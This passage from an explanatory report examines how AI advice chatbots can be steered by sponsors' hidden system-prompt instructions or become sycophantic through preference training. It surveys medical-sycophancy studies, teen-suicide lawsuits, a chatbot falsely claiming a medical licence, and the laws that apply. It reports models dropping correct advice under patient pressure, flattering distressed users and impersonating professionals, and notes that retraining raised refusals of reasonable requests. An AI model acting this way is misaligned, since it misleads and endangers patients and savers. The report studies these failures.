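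The company also had ordinary drug advertising, which doctors could recognise as advertising. The alert looked like neutral medical guidance, although it was inconsistent with the guidelines of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Doctors wrote many prescriptions after seeing sponsored alerts, but the Department of Justice did not report how many they would have written anyway. A patient who gets a similar suggestion from a chatbot lacks the professional training that these doctors could use to overrule the software.

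In the second case, the service owed its clients a fiduciary duty. Charles Schwab, an American broker, advertised its robo-adviser as having no advisory fee and no hidden fees. From March 2015 to November 2018, the portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% of clients' money in cash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid to clients.

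In June 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment advisers, charged three Schwab subsidiaries with misleading clients of their robo-adviser, an automated investment service. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), the firm's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash held in clients' portfolios would earn them less for the same risk. The subsidiaries told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash. They agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the findings.

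In a hypothetical portfolio with 15% in cash earning 1% and the rest earning 6%, holding the cash costs the client 0.75% of the whole portfolio each year. That is more than the 0.6-point difference in charges that left a saver with nearly 16% less after 30 years in the earlier example. The client might not notice, because holding cash looks prudent and every statement could be accurate.

### Human advisers and the effect of scale

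Human advisers have conflicts of interest too. For *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (2017), Anagol, Cole and Sarkar sent people posing as customers to life insurance agents in India. The agents mostly recommended unsuitable policies that paid them high commissions, even though a better alternative was available. In the United States, Egan's *Brokers versus Retail Investors* (2019) found that people often bought the more expensive of two otherwise identical bonds, and that brokers earned more for selling it. In an experiment by Greubel and colleagues, paid financial advisers steered most investors to the worse fund for a commission of £2.50.

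Human advisers can have conflicts of interest too, so a sponsored chatbot should be compared with the advice people would otherwise get, not with an ideal adviser. Someone whose only alternative is a salesman on commission may do better with a chatbot, especially if its operator earns nothing from her choice. Conflicts of interest in chatbots are still a concern, though, because a chatbot's operator can influence far more people at once.

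A firm that wants a thousand human advisers to push its most expensive fund has to train and pay them, and some will refuse, forget or warn a client they like. The operator of an AI adviser only has to change one paragraph in a system prompt. The new instruction applies to every conversation immediately, and the operator can withdraw it just as quickly. Practice Fusion's system already worked on something like this scale, generating more than 230 million alerts between 2016 and 2019, according to MedCity News' *Practice Fusion allegedly weaponized EHRs in kickback scheme*.

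Scale also makes small effects worth paying for. For example, a million people with £20,000 each might ask the same chatbot about funds, and an instruction to it might move only 5 in every 100 to a fund that charges 0.6 percentage points more. Each of those 50,000 people would lose about £120 in the first year, too little for most of them to notice or sue over, but together they would lose about £6 million. A salesman who moved the same share of his clients would hardly earn enough to make the dishonesty worthwhile.

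Second opinions also become less useful. A client who distrusts one broker can ask another, whose employer may pay him to sell something else. If she asks the same chatbot again, or has her brother ask, the same instruction shapes both answers, and their agreement may reassure her. For an independent opinion, she would have to consult a different company's system or a person. People unconnected to the operator may also try to alter the advice by planting material where a chatbot will read it.

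An operator that finds a mistake in its chatbot's instructions, however, can correct it for everyone at once, which no profession can do with its members. To find out whether a thousand brokers favour a fund, an investigator has to examine a great many conversations, while a chatbot's instructions are a single written text that the operator could hand over.

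## Chatbots that agree with the patient or client

A chatbot's advice might lean towards whatever the user already believes, even if no sponsor appears in its instructions. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes the chatbot's answers less accurate. It seems to come from the way companies train their models, so it can occur without an advertiser or a hidden goal.

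### Why training rewards agreement

Once a language model can write fluently, developers usually train it further on people's judgements. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, and the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. In a common version of this method, the scores *r* of answers A and B are related to the raters' choices by

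probability that raters prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two equally accurate answers 55% of the time. The second model will learn to give agreeable answers a bonus of about 0.2, the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45. The raters may not know they have this slight preference, but training rewards it repeatedly. The bonus can also outweigh a small loss of accuracy, especially if the raters can't judge accuracy well.

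*Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a paper on the limits of this kind of training, similarly describes assuming that the user is right as a way for a model to seem more helpful. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* reports that Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five commercial assistants across four kinds of task and concluded that training was the likely cause. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. The company later said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the signals that limited sycophancy.

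### An invented consultation

In an invented example, a man of 58 has taken a statin for two months, and his legs ache. He tells a chatbot that the drug is destroying his muscles. The chatbot answers that he knows his own body, that muscle pain is a recognised side effect, and that many patients feel their doctors ignored it. When it adds that there could be other causes, he objects, and it apologises and drops the point. A week later he tells his doctor that he has stopped taking the drug. She explains that people given dummy pills in trials report muscle pain almost as often, and she suggests a blood test. He has read that doctors ignore this complaint, so he takes her explanation as more evidence that he is right.

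Everything the chatbot told him about statins may be true, but the way it selected the facts is a problem. Batista and Griffiths (2026) explain the harm the same way in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. In their analysis, a perfectly rational person who receives examples that fit his own hypothesis, instead of examples drawn from the world as it is, becomes more certain without getting closer to the truth.

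Suppose the man starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the statin is to blame. The chatbot gives him three reasons to think so, and he treats each as twice as likely to come up if the statin is the cause as if it isn't. His odds rise from 1:1 to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8:1, which is a probability of 89%. But if he had blamed his new running shoes, the chatbot would have given him three reasons to blame the shoes. Because its reasons depend only on what he said, they are not evidence about the cause, and he should have stayed at 50%.

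Batista and Griffiths also ran an experiment in which people tried to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers. Those who used a GPT model with its default behaviour became 5.4 points more confident over three rounds, a small rise that varied a lot from person to person.

There is less evidence for the last step, in which the client stops listening to a professional. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, retell one case from a news report. In 2025 an AI system convinced Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia, that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make him worse. Neither was true. His son consulted two doctors who had written a study that the AI cited but misdescribed. They contradicted the AI, but Riley still refused treatment. He relented too late and died of the cancer. The retelling mentions no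 lawsuit. Nobody can know whether he would have accepted treatment if he had never used AI.

### Patients who insist on something false

A model can agree with a false statement even when it has the information to spot the error. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) showed this with drugs that have two names. Acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same medicine, so a request to explain why one is safer than the other makes no sense. The researchers tested 50 such pairs on five models that could match the names almost perfectly. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with these requests every time, and the best of the five, Llama3-70B, refused fewer than half.

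Simple changes helped a great deal. With a prompt that allowed refusal and included a reminder to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and gave the right reason in 94% of cases. Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini on 300 examples of illogical requests. Its refusal rate for similar requests about cancer drugs, which weren't in the training examples, rose from 12% to 100%. However, the retrained model complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, so some of the gain may have come from refusing more requests of every kind. All five models are now old, so the 100% figure is best treated as a result for an older model.

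More recent tests apply pressure over several messages. For *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) wrote 600 conversations in which a patient holds an unsafe belief, for instance that a worrying symptom can wait, and argues for it more forcefully with each message. They ran these on 20 models and counted how often an answer supported the belief.

| Patient's message | Answers that supported the unsafe belief |
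|---|---|
| First question | 5.9% |
| "It worked for me before" | 58.5% |
| Friends and family agree | 39.0% |
| An article or video says so | 73.4% |
| Demand that the chatbot agree | 75.7% |

The models nearly always started with safe advice, so a one-question test would have missed most of the failures. Many of the answers in the third row avoided taking a position, so the dip there is less encouraging than it looks. Explicitly telling the models not to be sycophantic lowered the share of unsafe answers over whole conversations from 58.0% to 43.9%.

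These rates probably overstate what most patients would encounter. Few people demand agreement four times in a row, many of the models were small or old, and Joy and Farhan counted an answer as unsafe if it supported the belief at all, even if it also included warnings. GPT-5.4-Mini had the lowest rate of unsafe answers, at 21.9%, but it still gave at least one in half of its conversations.

The newest measurements, from October 2026, include Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which people can use for free. Manoranjan and colleagues gave nine models 1,391 medical cases and had a simulated patient insist three times on a diagnosis, without adding any new symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis 23.2% of the time. When the wrong diagnosis resembled the correct one, the average was 32.1%, but Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it only 10.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 15.7%.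 When patients claimed to have a disease that the researchers had made up, Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted it, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted it in 2.8% of conversations, and Gemma-3-27B, an older model, accepted it in half.

Current models are much better at rejecting nonsense, but they still accept plausible mistakes fairly often, and patients are more likely to make those. GPT-5.6 Luna also changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a similar disease, usually to one the patient hadn't suggested. Patients who only expressed doubt led the models to change their diagnosis more often than most of those who argued for a particular disease.

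Some of these changes may have been reasonable. Many of the cases were hard enough that a strong model's first diagnosis is wrong about half the time, and a good doctor might also reconsider when a patient objects. But a doctor would look in the case for a reason to change the diagnosis, and these patients had given no reason for their objections.

### Warmth and distressed users

People who are ill or frightened often want kindness as well as information, and companies train their chatbots to sound warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how this affects the answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions that have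 a correct answer.

The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models' on average, and 8.6 points higher on medical exam questions. When the user stated a wrong belief, the gap was 11 points.

Adding a sentence expressing sadness to the question widened the gap from 7.4 to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. A sad user may therefore get a less reliable answer when they most need a reliable one, and probably won't suspect it, because the answer is also kinder.

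Ibrahim and colleagues also trained the same models on cold, terse replies. This caused no comparable drop, so the extra training alone wasn't to blame. All the warm models except the smallest did about as well as before on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company relying on those tests could miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

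Chatbots may be able to be kind without being inaccurate. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested 19 models in simulated emergency consultations with patients who pressed for care that medical guidelines advise against. Some models gave in every time, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini never did in 75 consultations each, despite instructions to be empathetic. The researchers didn't measure whether the replies came across as kind. Still, it looks like developers can reduce the trade-off between kindness and accuracy, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists.

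### When agreeable advice still helps

All of these tests measure what a model writes, but in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured what people did after reading it. Their results are more reassuring.

The researchers gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30. Several were financial, such as dividing money between a savings account and a stock market fund, saving for a week at 2% interest, or working out a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either on their own or after talking for about three minutes with a chatbot running GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. For some of these conversations, the researchers had told the chatbot to make people feel confident in their leaning.

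Even without that instruction the chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. If people had taken this at face value, those leaning towards shares would have bought more of them and those leaning towards savings would have bought fewer. Conlon and Schwardmann measured this as

change in polarisation = *β*₁ − *β*₂

where *β*₁ is the chatbot's effect on the choices of people leaning up (towards more shares, say) and *β*₂ is its effect on those leaning down. A positive result means that the chatbot pushed the two groups apart. The result was −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216 standard deviations, so it brought them closer together. Without a chatbot the groups ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the conversation closed roughly a fifth of that gap. Financial decisions did not differ significantly from the rest.

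Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the opposite. The likely explanation for the result is that 38% of the considerations the chatbot raised still went against the user's leaning, and the user was more likely to have overlooked those. On questions with a correct answer, people who had talked to the chatbot made smaller errors.

Flattery still affected participants. The chatbot version told to build their confidence left the two groups about as far apart as having no chatbot did. It also seemed to reduce errors less than the ordinary version did, while making people more certain of their answers. That combination is worrying in an adviser, because a client who feels sure has little reason to get a second opinion.

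Participants had probably formed their leanings only a minute earlier, about tasks they had never seen. A leaning like that is easier to give up than faith in a share someone has defended to a spouse for two years. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or ego is involved, and the evidence from personal conflicts suggests that it does.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that people who discussed a real quarrel with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right, less willing to make peace and keener to use the chatbot again. They also found that AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The two studies are compatible because a sycophantic adviser can be worse than a frank one but still better than none. As Conlon and Schwardmann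 point out, Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that challenged the user, not with having no chatbot.

Legal disputes resemble those quarrels, since the client has an opponent and usually tells only one side. But nobody seems to have measured sycophancy in legal advice. Nippon Life claims that ChatGPT told Dela Torre her lawyer was gaslighting her, but this claim is untested. Some people in the JUSTICE study wanted comfort as well as advice, which shows how the problem could arise.

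### What happens outside the laboratory

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on a sample of a million conversations from ordinary use of the company's chatbot in March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health made up 27% of these and personal finance 11%. An automatic check found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't, the same pattern as in the medical tests.

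Anthropic then built artificial conversations around the ways people push back and used them to train newer models. It tested these models by giving them the first part of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it was less sycophantic on other subjects too. Anthropic used its own model to judge the responses and says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training. The figures are useful mainly because outsiders can't see such conversations.

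Commercial pressure may not make the problem steadily worse. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more reasons for the user's leaning than against it, but the newer ones were not clearly more sycophantic. Participants also rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful. People seem to like some agreement, but only up to a point, which gives companies a reason to avoid obvious flattery but not to remove the milder kind.

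### Chatbots used as therapists

Therapists have to reassure people, so it's harder to say when agreement becomes a fault. A client who has lost her job may need to hear that her distress makes sense. But with some conditions, reassurance is part of the illness. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* gives the example of a patient who asks whether he could have caught HIV from a door handle. A skilled clinician would let him find out that he can touch the handle without the disaster he expects. A chatbot may instead list unlikely ways he could have been infected and then soothe him. He feels better for an hour, but the chatbot has treated his fear as reasonable, and he'll probably ask again.

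Chatbots built for therapy can help. Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested one, called Therabot, in a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The 210 participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at risk of an eating disorder. Half used Therabot for four weeks and the rest went on a waiting list. Therabot users' depression symptoms fell by about half on average and their anxiety symptoms by nearly a third, both larger drops than in the waiting-list group.

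The trial doesn't show that Therabot works as well as a therapist, because none of the participants saw one, and those on the waiting list knew they were getting no treatment. The researchers had also trained Therabot on therapeutic conversations written for the purpose, and staff monitored its messages so that they could step in, safeguards that people who confide in a general chatbot don't have.

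The best-known cases of alleged harm involve teenagers who used general or companion chatbots. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with invented personalities on the chatbot service Character.AI. His mother sued the company and Google. A federal judge let most of her claims go ahead in May 2025. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death.

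The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, validated his darkest thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. No court had ruled on the allegations by then.

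Neither case can show how common such harm is, and both teenagers may have been in danger for other reasons. But in both, a warm chatbot allegedly went along with a distressed person's beliefs over a long conversation, which is the failure we would expect from the experiments. Some American states have since restricted the use of AI in therapy.

### Whether sycophancy is manipulation

Philosophers who define manipulation as intentional would say that sycophancy isn't manipulation, since nobody decided that the man with aching legs should stop his statin. It isn't steering either, because only the man himself chose that option. A wider definition of manipulation could also count a tactful doctor who starts with the good news as manipulative.

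El-Sayed and colleagues, however, define manipulation by its likely effect, and sycophancy can fit their definition well. It exploits people's known bias towards evidence that confirms what they think, without their noticing. The harm to a patient's judgement is the same whether or not anyone intended it. It is also hard now for developers to claim ignorance. A company that knows its training rewards agreement, and continues because users enjoy the result, has chosen how its chatbot influences people, even if it has no view on a particular topic such as statins.

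The definition based on effects seems more useful for protecting clients. Under that definition, an agreeable answer is manipulative only if it probably damages the person's decision-making, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment a moderately sycophantic chatbot improved decisions on average. The word "manipulative" fits better when a chatbot abandons correct advice because a frightened patient objected. Whether the company is to blame is a separate question that depends on what it knew and could have changed.

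### The duty to give unwelcome advice

Human professionals are tempted to please people too. A doctor may prescribe an antibiotic for a cold because the patient expects one and others are waiting, and a lawyer who gives discouraging advice may lose the fee. Both professions have rules against giving in. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, require lawyers to give candid advice, and the official commentary says they should not hold back because the client may be unhappy. A doctor who hides a poor prognosis to spare a patient's feelings usually prevents her from giving informed consent.

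These duties give professionals a reason to be frank even when it displeases the client, though they don't guarantee frankness. By the insurer's account, Dela Torre's lawyer lost her as a client after giving her an unwelcome answer, but he would have put his licence at risk by encouraging her. When a chatbot gives an unwelcome answer, the user's thumbs-down can be used to train it. Unless the developer gives at least as much weight to whether the advice was right as to these ratings, the chatbot learns to avoid the kind of answer the lawyer was obliged to give.

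## Laws, duties and tests that could protect the user

Professional rules require lawyers to be candid with clients even when the advice is unwelcome, and a regulator can punish lawyers who break them. No general duty like this applies to chatbots. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed several substitutes, some of which are already law, but each provides only part of what a client gets from a human professional. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

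| Measure | What it would restore | Who enforces it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 489 | Honesty about whether a licensed person is giving health advice | State licensing boards | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois's AI therapy law | Treatment by a licensed therapist | State licensing department | In force since August 2025 |
| New York's S7263 | Honesty about credentials in medicine, law and some other professions | State attorney general | Not passed |
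| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Freedom from seriously harmful manipulation | National authorities | In force since February 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Checks on the most capable models for manipulation | European Commission's AI Office | Voluntary |
| UK rules on financial advice | Suitable advice and a way to complain | Financial Conduct Authority | In force for authorised firms |
| SEC proposal of 2023 | Investment software free of conflicts of interest | SEC | Withdrawn in June 2025 |
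| Duty of loyalty | Advice that serves the user | Courts or a regulator | Proposed by scholars |

### Chatbots that claim to hold a licence

Pennsylvania's medical board filed a complaint on 1 May 2026 over a chatbot on Character.AI, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The chatbot was a character named Emilie, which Character.AI described as a "Doctor of psychiatry". When a state investigator told it about feeling sad and empty, it offered to book an assessment. According to the lawsuit, as reported by New Hampshire Public Radio (2026), the chatbot said that assessing whether medication might help was within its remit as a doctor. It also allegedly claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London and gave a fake licence number.

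California's AB 489 extends the state's bans on false healthcare titles to companies that develop or deploy AI (LegiScan, *Assembly Bill No. 489*, 2025). The law also forbids wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, so a chatbot that called itself a doctor in 10,000 conversations could in principle result in 10,000 violations.

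The boards that license health professionals enforce the law and can ask a court to stop a company. The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* also lists cease-and-desist letters, citations and formal discipline as ways to enforce it. Discipline works best against people who hold a licence, so it is less suited to technology companies, which don't have one.

AB 489 covers only health professions, so it doesn't stop a chatbot from posing as a lawyer or financial adviser. Nevada and Tennessee have comparable laws, according to the law firm Dechert. A more basic limit of all such laws is that a chatbot can be honest about being AI and still give bad or steered advice. In the British legal study, laypeople who knew which answers came from ChatGPT rated them about as highly as the lawyers' answers. A ban on false credentials would protect people who talk to Emilie but change little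 for someone who asks ChatGPT about a lump.

### Therapy only from licensed people

Illinois restricts the service itself as well as the title. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect emotions or make treatment decisions on its own. They must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The state's licensing department can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing. The department's announcement, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (IDFPR, 2025), presents the law as a way to protect patients from unregulated AI.

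The law is also unusually strict about consent. Before a therapist uses AI to help with notes from a recorded session, the client must learn what the tool is for and agree in writing, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count. Users of consumer chatbots rarely get a process this close to informed consent.

But the act exempts self-help materials that are open to the public and don't "purport to offer therapy", and it isn't clear whether a chatbot can count as self-help material. The act defines therapy broadly enough to include any service that improves a person's mental health, which might cover a general chatbot that comforts someone after a divorce. A company will prefer to be exempt, and can strengthen its claim to the exemption by calling its product a companion or a wellness coach.

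The Illinois law protects patients from products sold with exaggerated claims, but it may also keep out products that have been tested. Therabot reduced symptoms of depression in a randomised trial in which staff monitored its messages, yet offering it as therapy in Illinois would probably be illegal. A general chatbot that nobody has tested on people with depression could stay available as long as it didn't claim to be a therapist.

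### New York's attempt to make operators liable

Neither of these laws provides compensation for users who are harmed. An early version of New York's Senate Bill S7263 would have barred companies from letting a chatbot give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it, and would have allowed users to sue for their losses. A committee of lawyers backed the bill in the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026).

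Oliver Roberts, a law lecturer who also runs an AI company, criticised the New York bill in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026). He objected that the bill claimed to target impersonation but didn't require any false claim, so an operator could be liable even if its chatbot plainly said it wasn't a lawyer. He also argued that nobody could be sure when information became "substantive". He proposed a narrower law against false claims of a licence or human review.

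The Senate largely took that route when it amended the bill on 26 May 2026. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), forbids operators to knowingly let a chatbot impersonate a real or fictitious professional. The ban covers medicine, law, psychology and several other licensed professions, but not financial advisers. Telling users they are talking to a machine would not excuse the operator. The operator would not be liable if a user deliberately bypassed its safeguards to produce the impersonation.

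The amendment also removed the user's right to sue. Only the attorney general could bring a case, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million for a violation lasting a year. That amount might worry a small company but would hardly matter to a large one. The bill's title still refers to "liability for damages", although an injured user could no longer claim them directly.

Roberts also complained that the bill spared developers such as OpenAI, because it excludes companies that license their technology to an operator. This is only partly right, since OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself and so would seem to be its operator. The exclusion matters when a clinic or letting company builds its own chatbot on OpenAI's model, because the business would then be liable for behaviour that OpenAI's training may have caused.

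The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June (LegiScan, *NY S07263*, 2025), and the legislature adjourned that month for the rest of the year (Newsday, 2026). New York's two-year session ends with 2026, so supporters will probably have to reintroduce the bill in January.

### Whether Washington could override the states

State AI laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat federal rules as overriding some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) pointed out in late November that none of these moves is a statute.

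The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Laws against fake doctors would probably survive, since they fall outside those areas. But a state might not be able to require independent audits of whether a model manipulates patients. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the Utah lawmaker Doug Fiefia objected that the bill would restrict states for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". The technology industry's representative on the same panel replied that conflicting state rules are costly, particularly for small companies.

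### Europe's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act regulates influence itself, whatever title the chatbot uses. It has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The main ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A second ban, with the same condition about harm, covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

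Suppose a bank secretly instructs its chatbot to recommend a fund that charges 0.6 percentage points more than an identical one. A saver with £20,000 loses about £120 in the first year and, as in the earlier example, is about £16,600 worse off after 30 years. The first-year loss hardly seems significant but the 30-year loss clearly is, so whether the bank has broken the law could depend on how far ahead the authority looks. For a one-off purchase, such as an overpriced supplement, there is no long-term loss to consider.

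*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) notes that the European Commission's guidelines set a high threshold for the size of the harm. Akbulut and colleagues add that small harms to individuals may amount to a large harm to society. Article 5 mentions harm to a "group of persons", so an authority might try to add up 50,000 losses of £120, but it is far from certain that a court would accept the total as one significant harm.

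Li and colleagues also argue that the word "purposefully" excludes sycophancy, because nobody plans a chatbot's habit of agreeing. Their reading may be too strict, since the article also covers techniques that distort behaviour without aiming to, and under the Act's preamble the harm need not be intended. Still, a company could plausibly reply that its chatbot's agreeableness was a side effect of training, not a technique. A hidden instruction to favour a fund would be much easier to prove, if the authority could obtain it.

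The EU's older law on unfair commercial practices may suit small losses better, because it doesn't require significant harm. A trader can break it by misleading consumers in a way that is likely to change what they buy. The law covers the bank's chatbot well, but it is less help when a free chatbot flatters a patient into stopping his statin, because that chatbot isn't selling him anything.

The AI Act also has an accuracy rule, but it applies only to uses classed as high-risk, such as hiring and education. Li and colleagues point out that ordinary health questions to a general chatbot usually fall outside it. Even a perfect accuracy rule would not cover steered advice that contained only true statements. Li and colleagues are also sceptical of the Act's duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and say that warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" protect the company more than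 the user.

### The code for the most capable models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have extra duties under the AI Act. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Every signatory must assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. It must test how far its model could change people's beliefs or behaviour, decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, reduce any risk above that level and report to the Commission's AI Office.

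The code describes manipulation as a strategic effort aimed at large populations or at powerful decision-makers. An election campaign run by chatbots fits that description better than a bank's chatbot steering customers toward the bank's own funds, even if the bank has millions of customers. The code is also addressed to the company that trained the model, but the operator usually writes the instruction that steers the user.

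Li and colleagues criticise the Act for deciding which models need extra checks largely by the computing power used to train them. They argue that a smaller model can mislead people just as well and may have weaker safeguards. The experiments give this argument some support, because GPT-5 mini, a small model, was clearly better than paid laypeople at steering investors to the worse fund.

### Information and advice in finance

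Financial regulators have long had to separate general information from advice. In Britain, a website that says index funds usually cost less than managed ones is giving information. A firm that asks about a woman's age, debts and savings and then tells her to put £20,000 in a particular fund is making a personal recommendation. The firm needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and must check that the fund suits her. If the advice was unsuitable, she can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to compensate her.

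Many people want more than general information but find full advice too expensive. Rules that the FCA published in December 2025, to take effect in April 2026, let authorised firms offer them "targeted support". A firm may suggest a course of action designed for a group of people in similar circumstances, such as those who hold a lot of cash and no investments, without fully reviewing each person's finances. A bank's chatbot seems well suited to this service.

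The FCA said in 2025 that it didn't plan special rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. The most important is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. This approach makes sense for an assistant like the one Lloyds announced, because the bank is responsible whether an employee or a chatbot wrote the recommendation.

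It works less well for a general chatbot. Someone who asks ChatGPT which fund to buy and mentions her age and savings may get an answer that reads like a personal recommendation. But OpenAI doesn't present itself as an authorised adviser, and it is unclear when such an answer would legally count as regulated advice. If the answer is bad, she will probably have no authorised firm to complain about. The gap affects many people. Greubel and colleagues cite a survey of 836 British retail investors in which 43% said they would use AI when deciding where to invest.

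In American law, anyone paid to advise others about securities may count as an investment adviser, with a fiduciary duty to clients. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that this didn't apply to the publisher of an investment newsletter, because the newsletter gave every reader the same impersonal advice. A chatbot that reads a user's bank balances before it answers can tailor its advice to that user, but such chatbots didn't exist when lawmakers and judges defined an adviser.

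In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that dealt with software more directly. Brokers and investment advisers would have had to check any predictive technology they used with investors for conflicts of interest, and eliminate or neutralise those that put the firm's interest first. Disclosing the conflicts wouldn't have been enough. Firms objected that the definition of the technology could include an ordinary spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with several others from its previous leadership.

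Later experiments have strengthened the idea behind the proposal, though the objection to the definition was reasonable. Telling investors that a bank had an interest didn't measurably weaken its chatbot's influence, and "Sponsored" labels did little to protect book buyers. Advisers' fiduciary duty and the best-interest rule for brokers still apply, so the SEC can act against a firm that steers its clients. It acted against Schwab, but only in 2022, more than seven years after Schwab's robo-adviser began moving clients' cash to the company's own bank.

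### A duty of loyalty

Most of these rules apply when there is a harm or a false statement, which an expert's client is badly placed to notice. A duty of loyalty would address the adviser's interests directly. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some online companies resemble doctors and lawyers because people depend on them, give them private information and can't see what they do with it. He proposed that these companies owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though less demanding ones than a doctor's. Anthony Aguirre and colleagues similarly argued in *AI Loyalty* (2020) that AI systems that advise people should be designed to put the user's interests first and be open about any conflicts that remain.

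The strongest legal reason for such a duty is that it doesn't depend on proof of loss. In traditional fiduciary law, an adviser who makes a secret profit from a client's business may have to hand it over even if the client lost nothing. If that rule applied to the bank's chatbot, a court could take away the roughly £6 million the bank gained from 50,000 savers, without proof that losing £120 significantly harmed any of them. The bank would then have much less reason to steer savers.

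The duty of loyalty is also well suited to protecting the private information people give chatbots about their debts, health and work. Privacy law mainly limits who can see that information, but the duty would also limit how the company uses it in the conversation itself.

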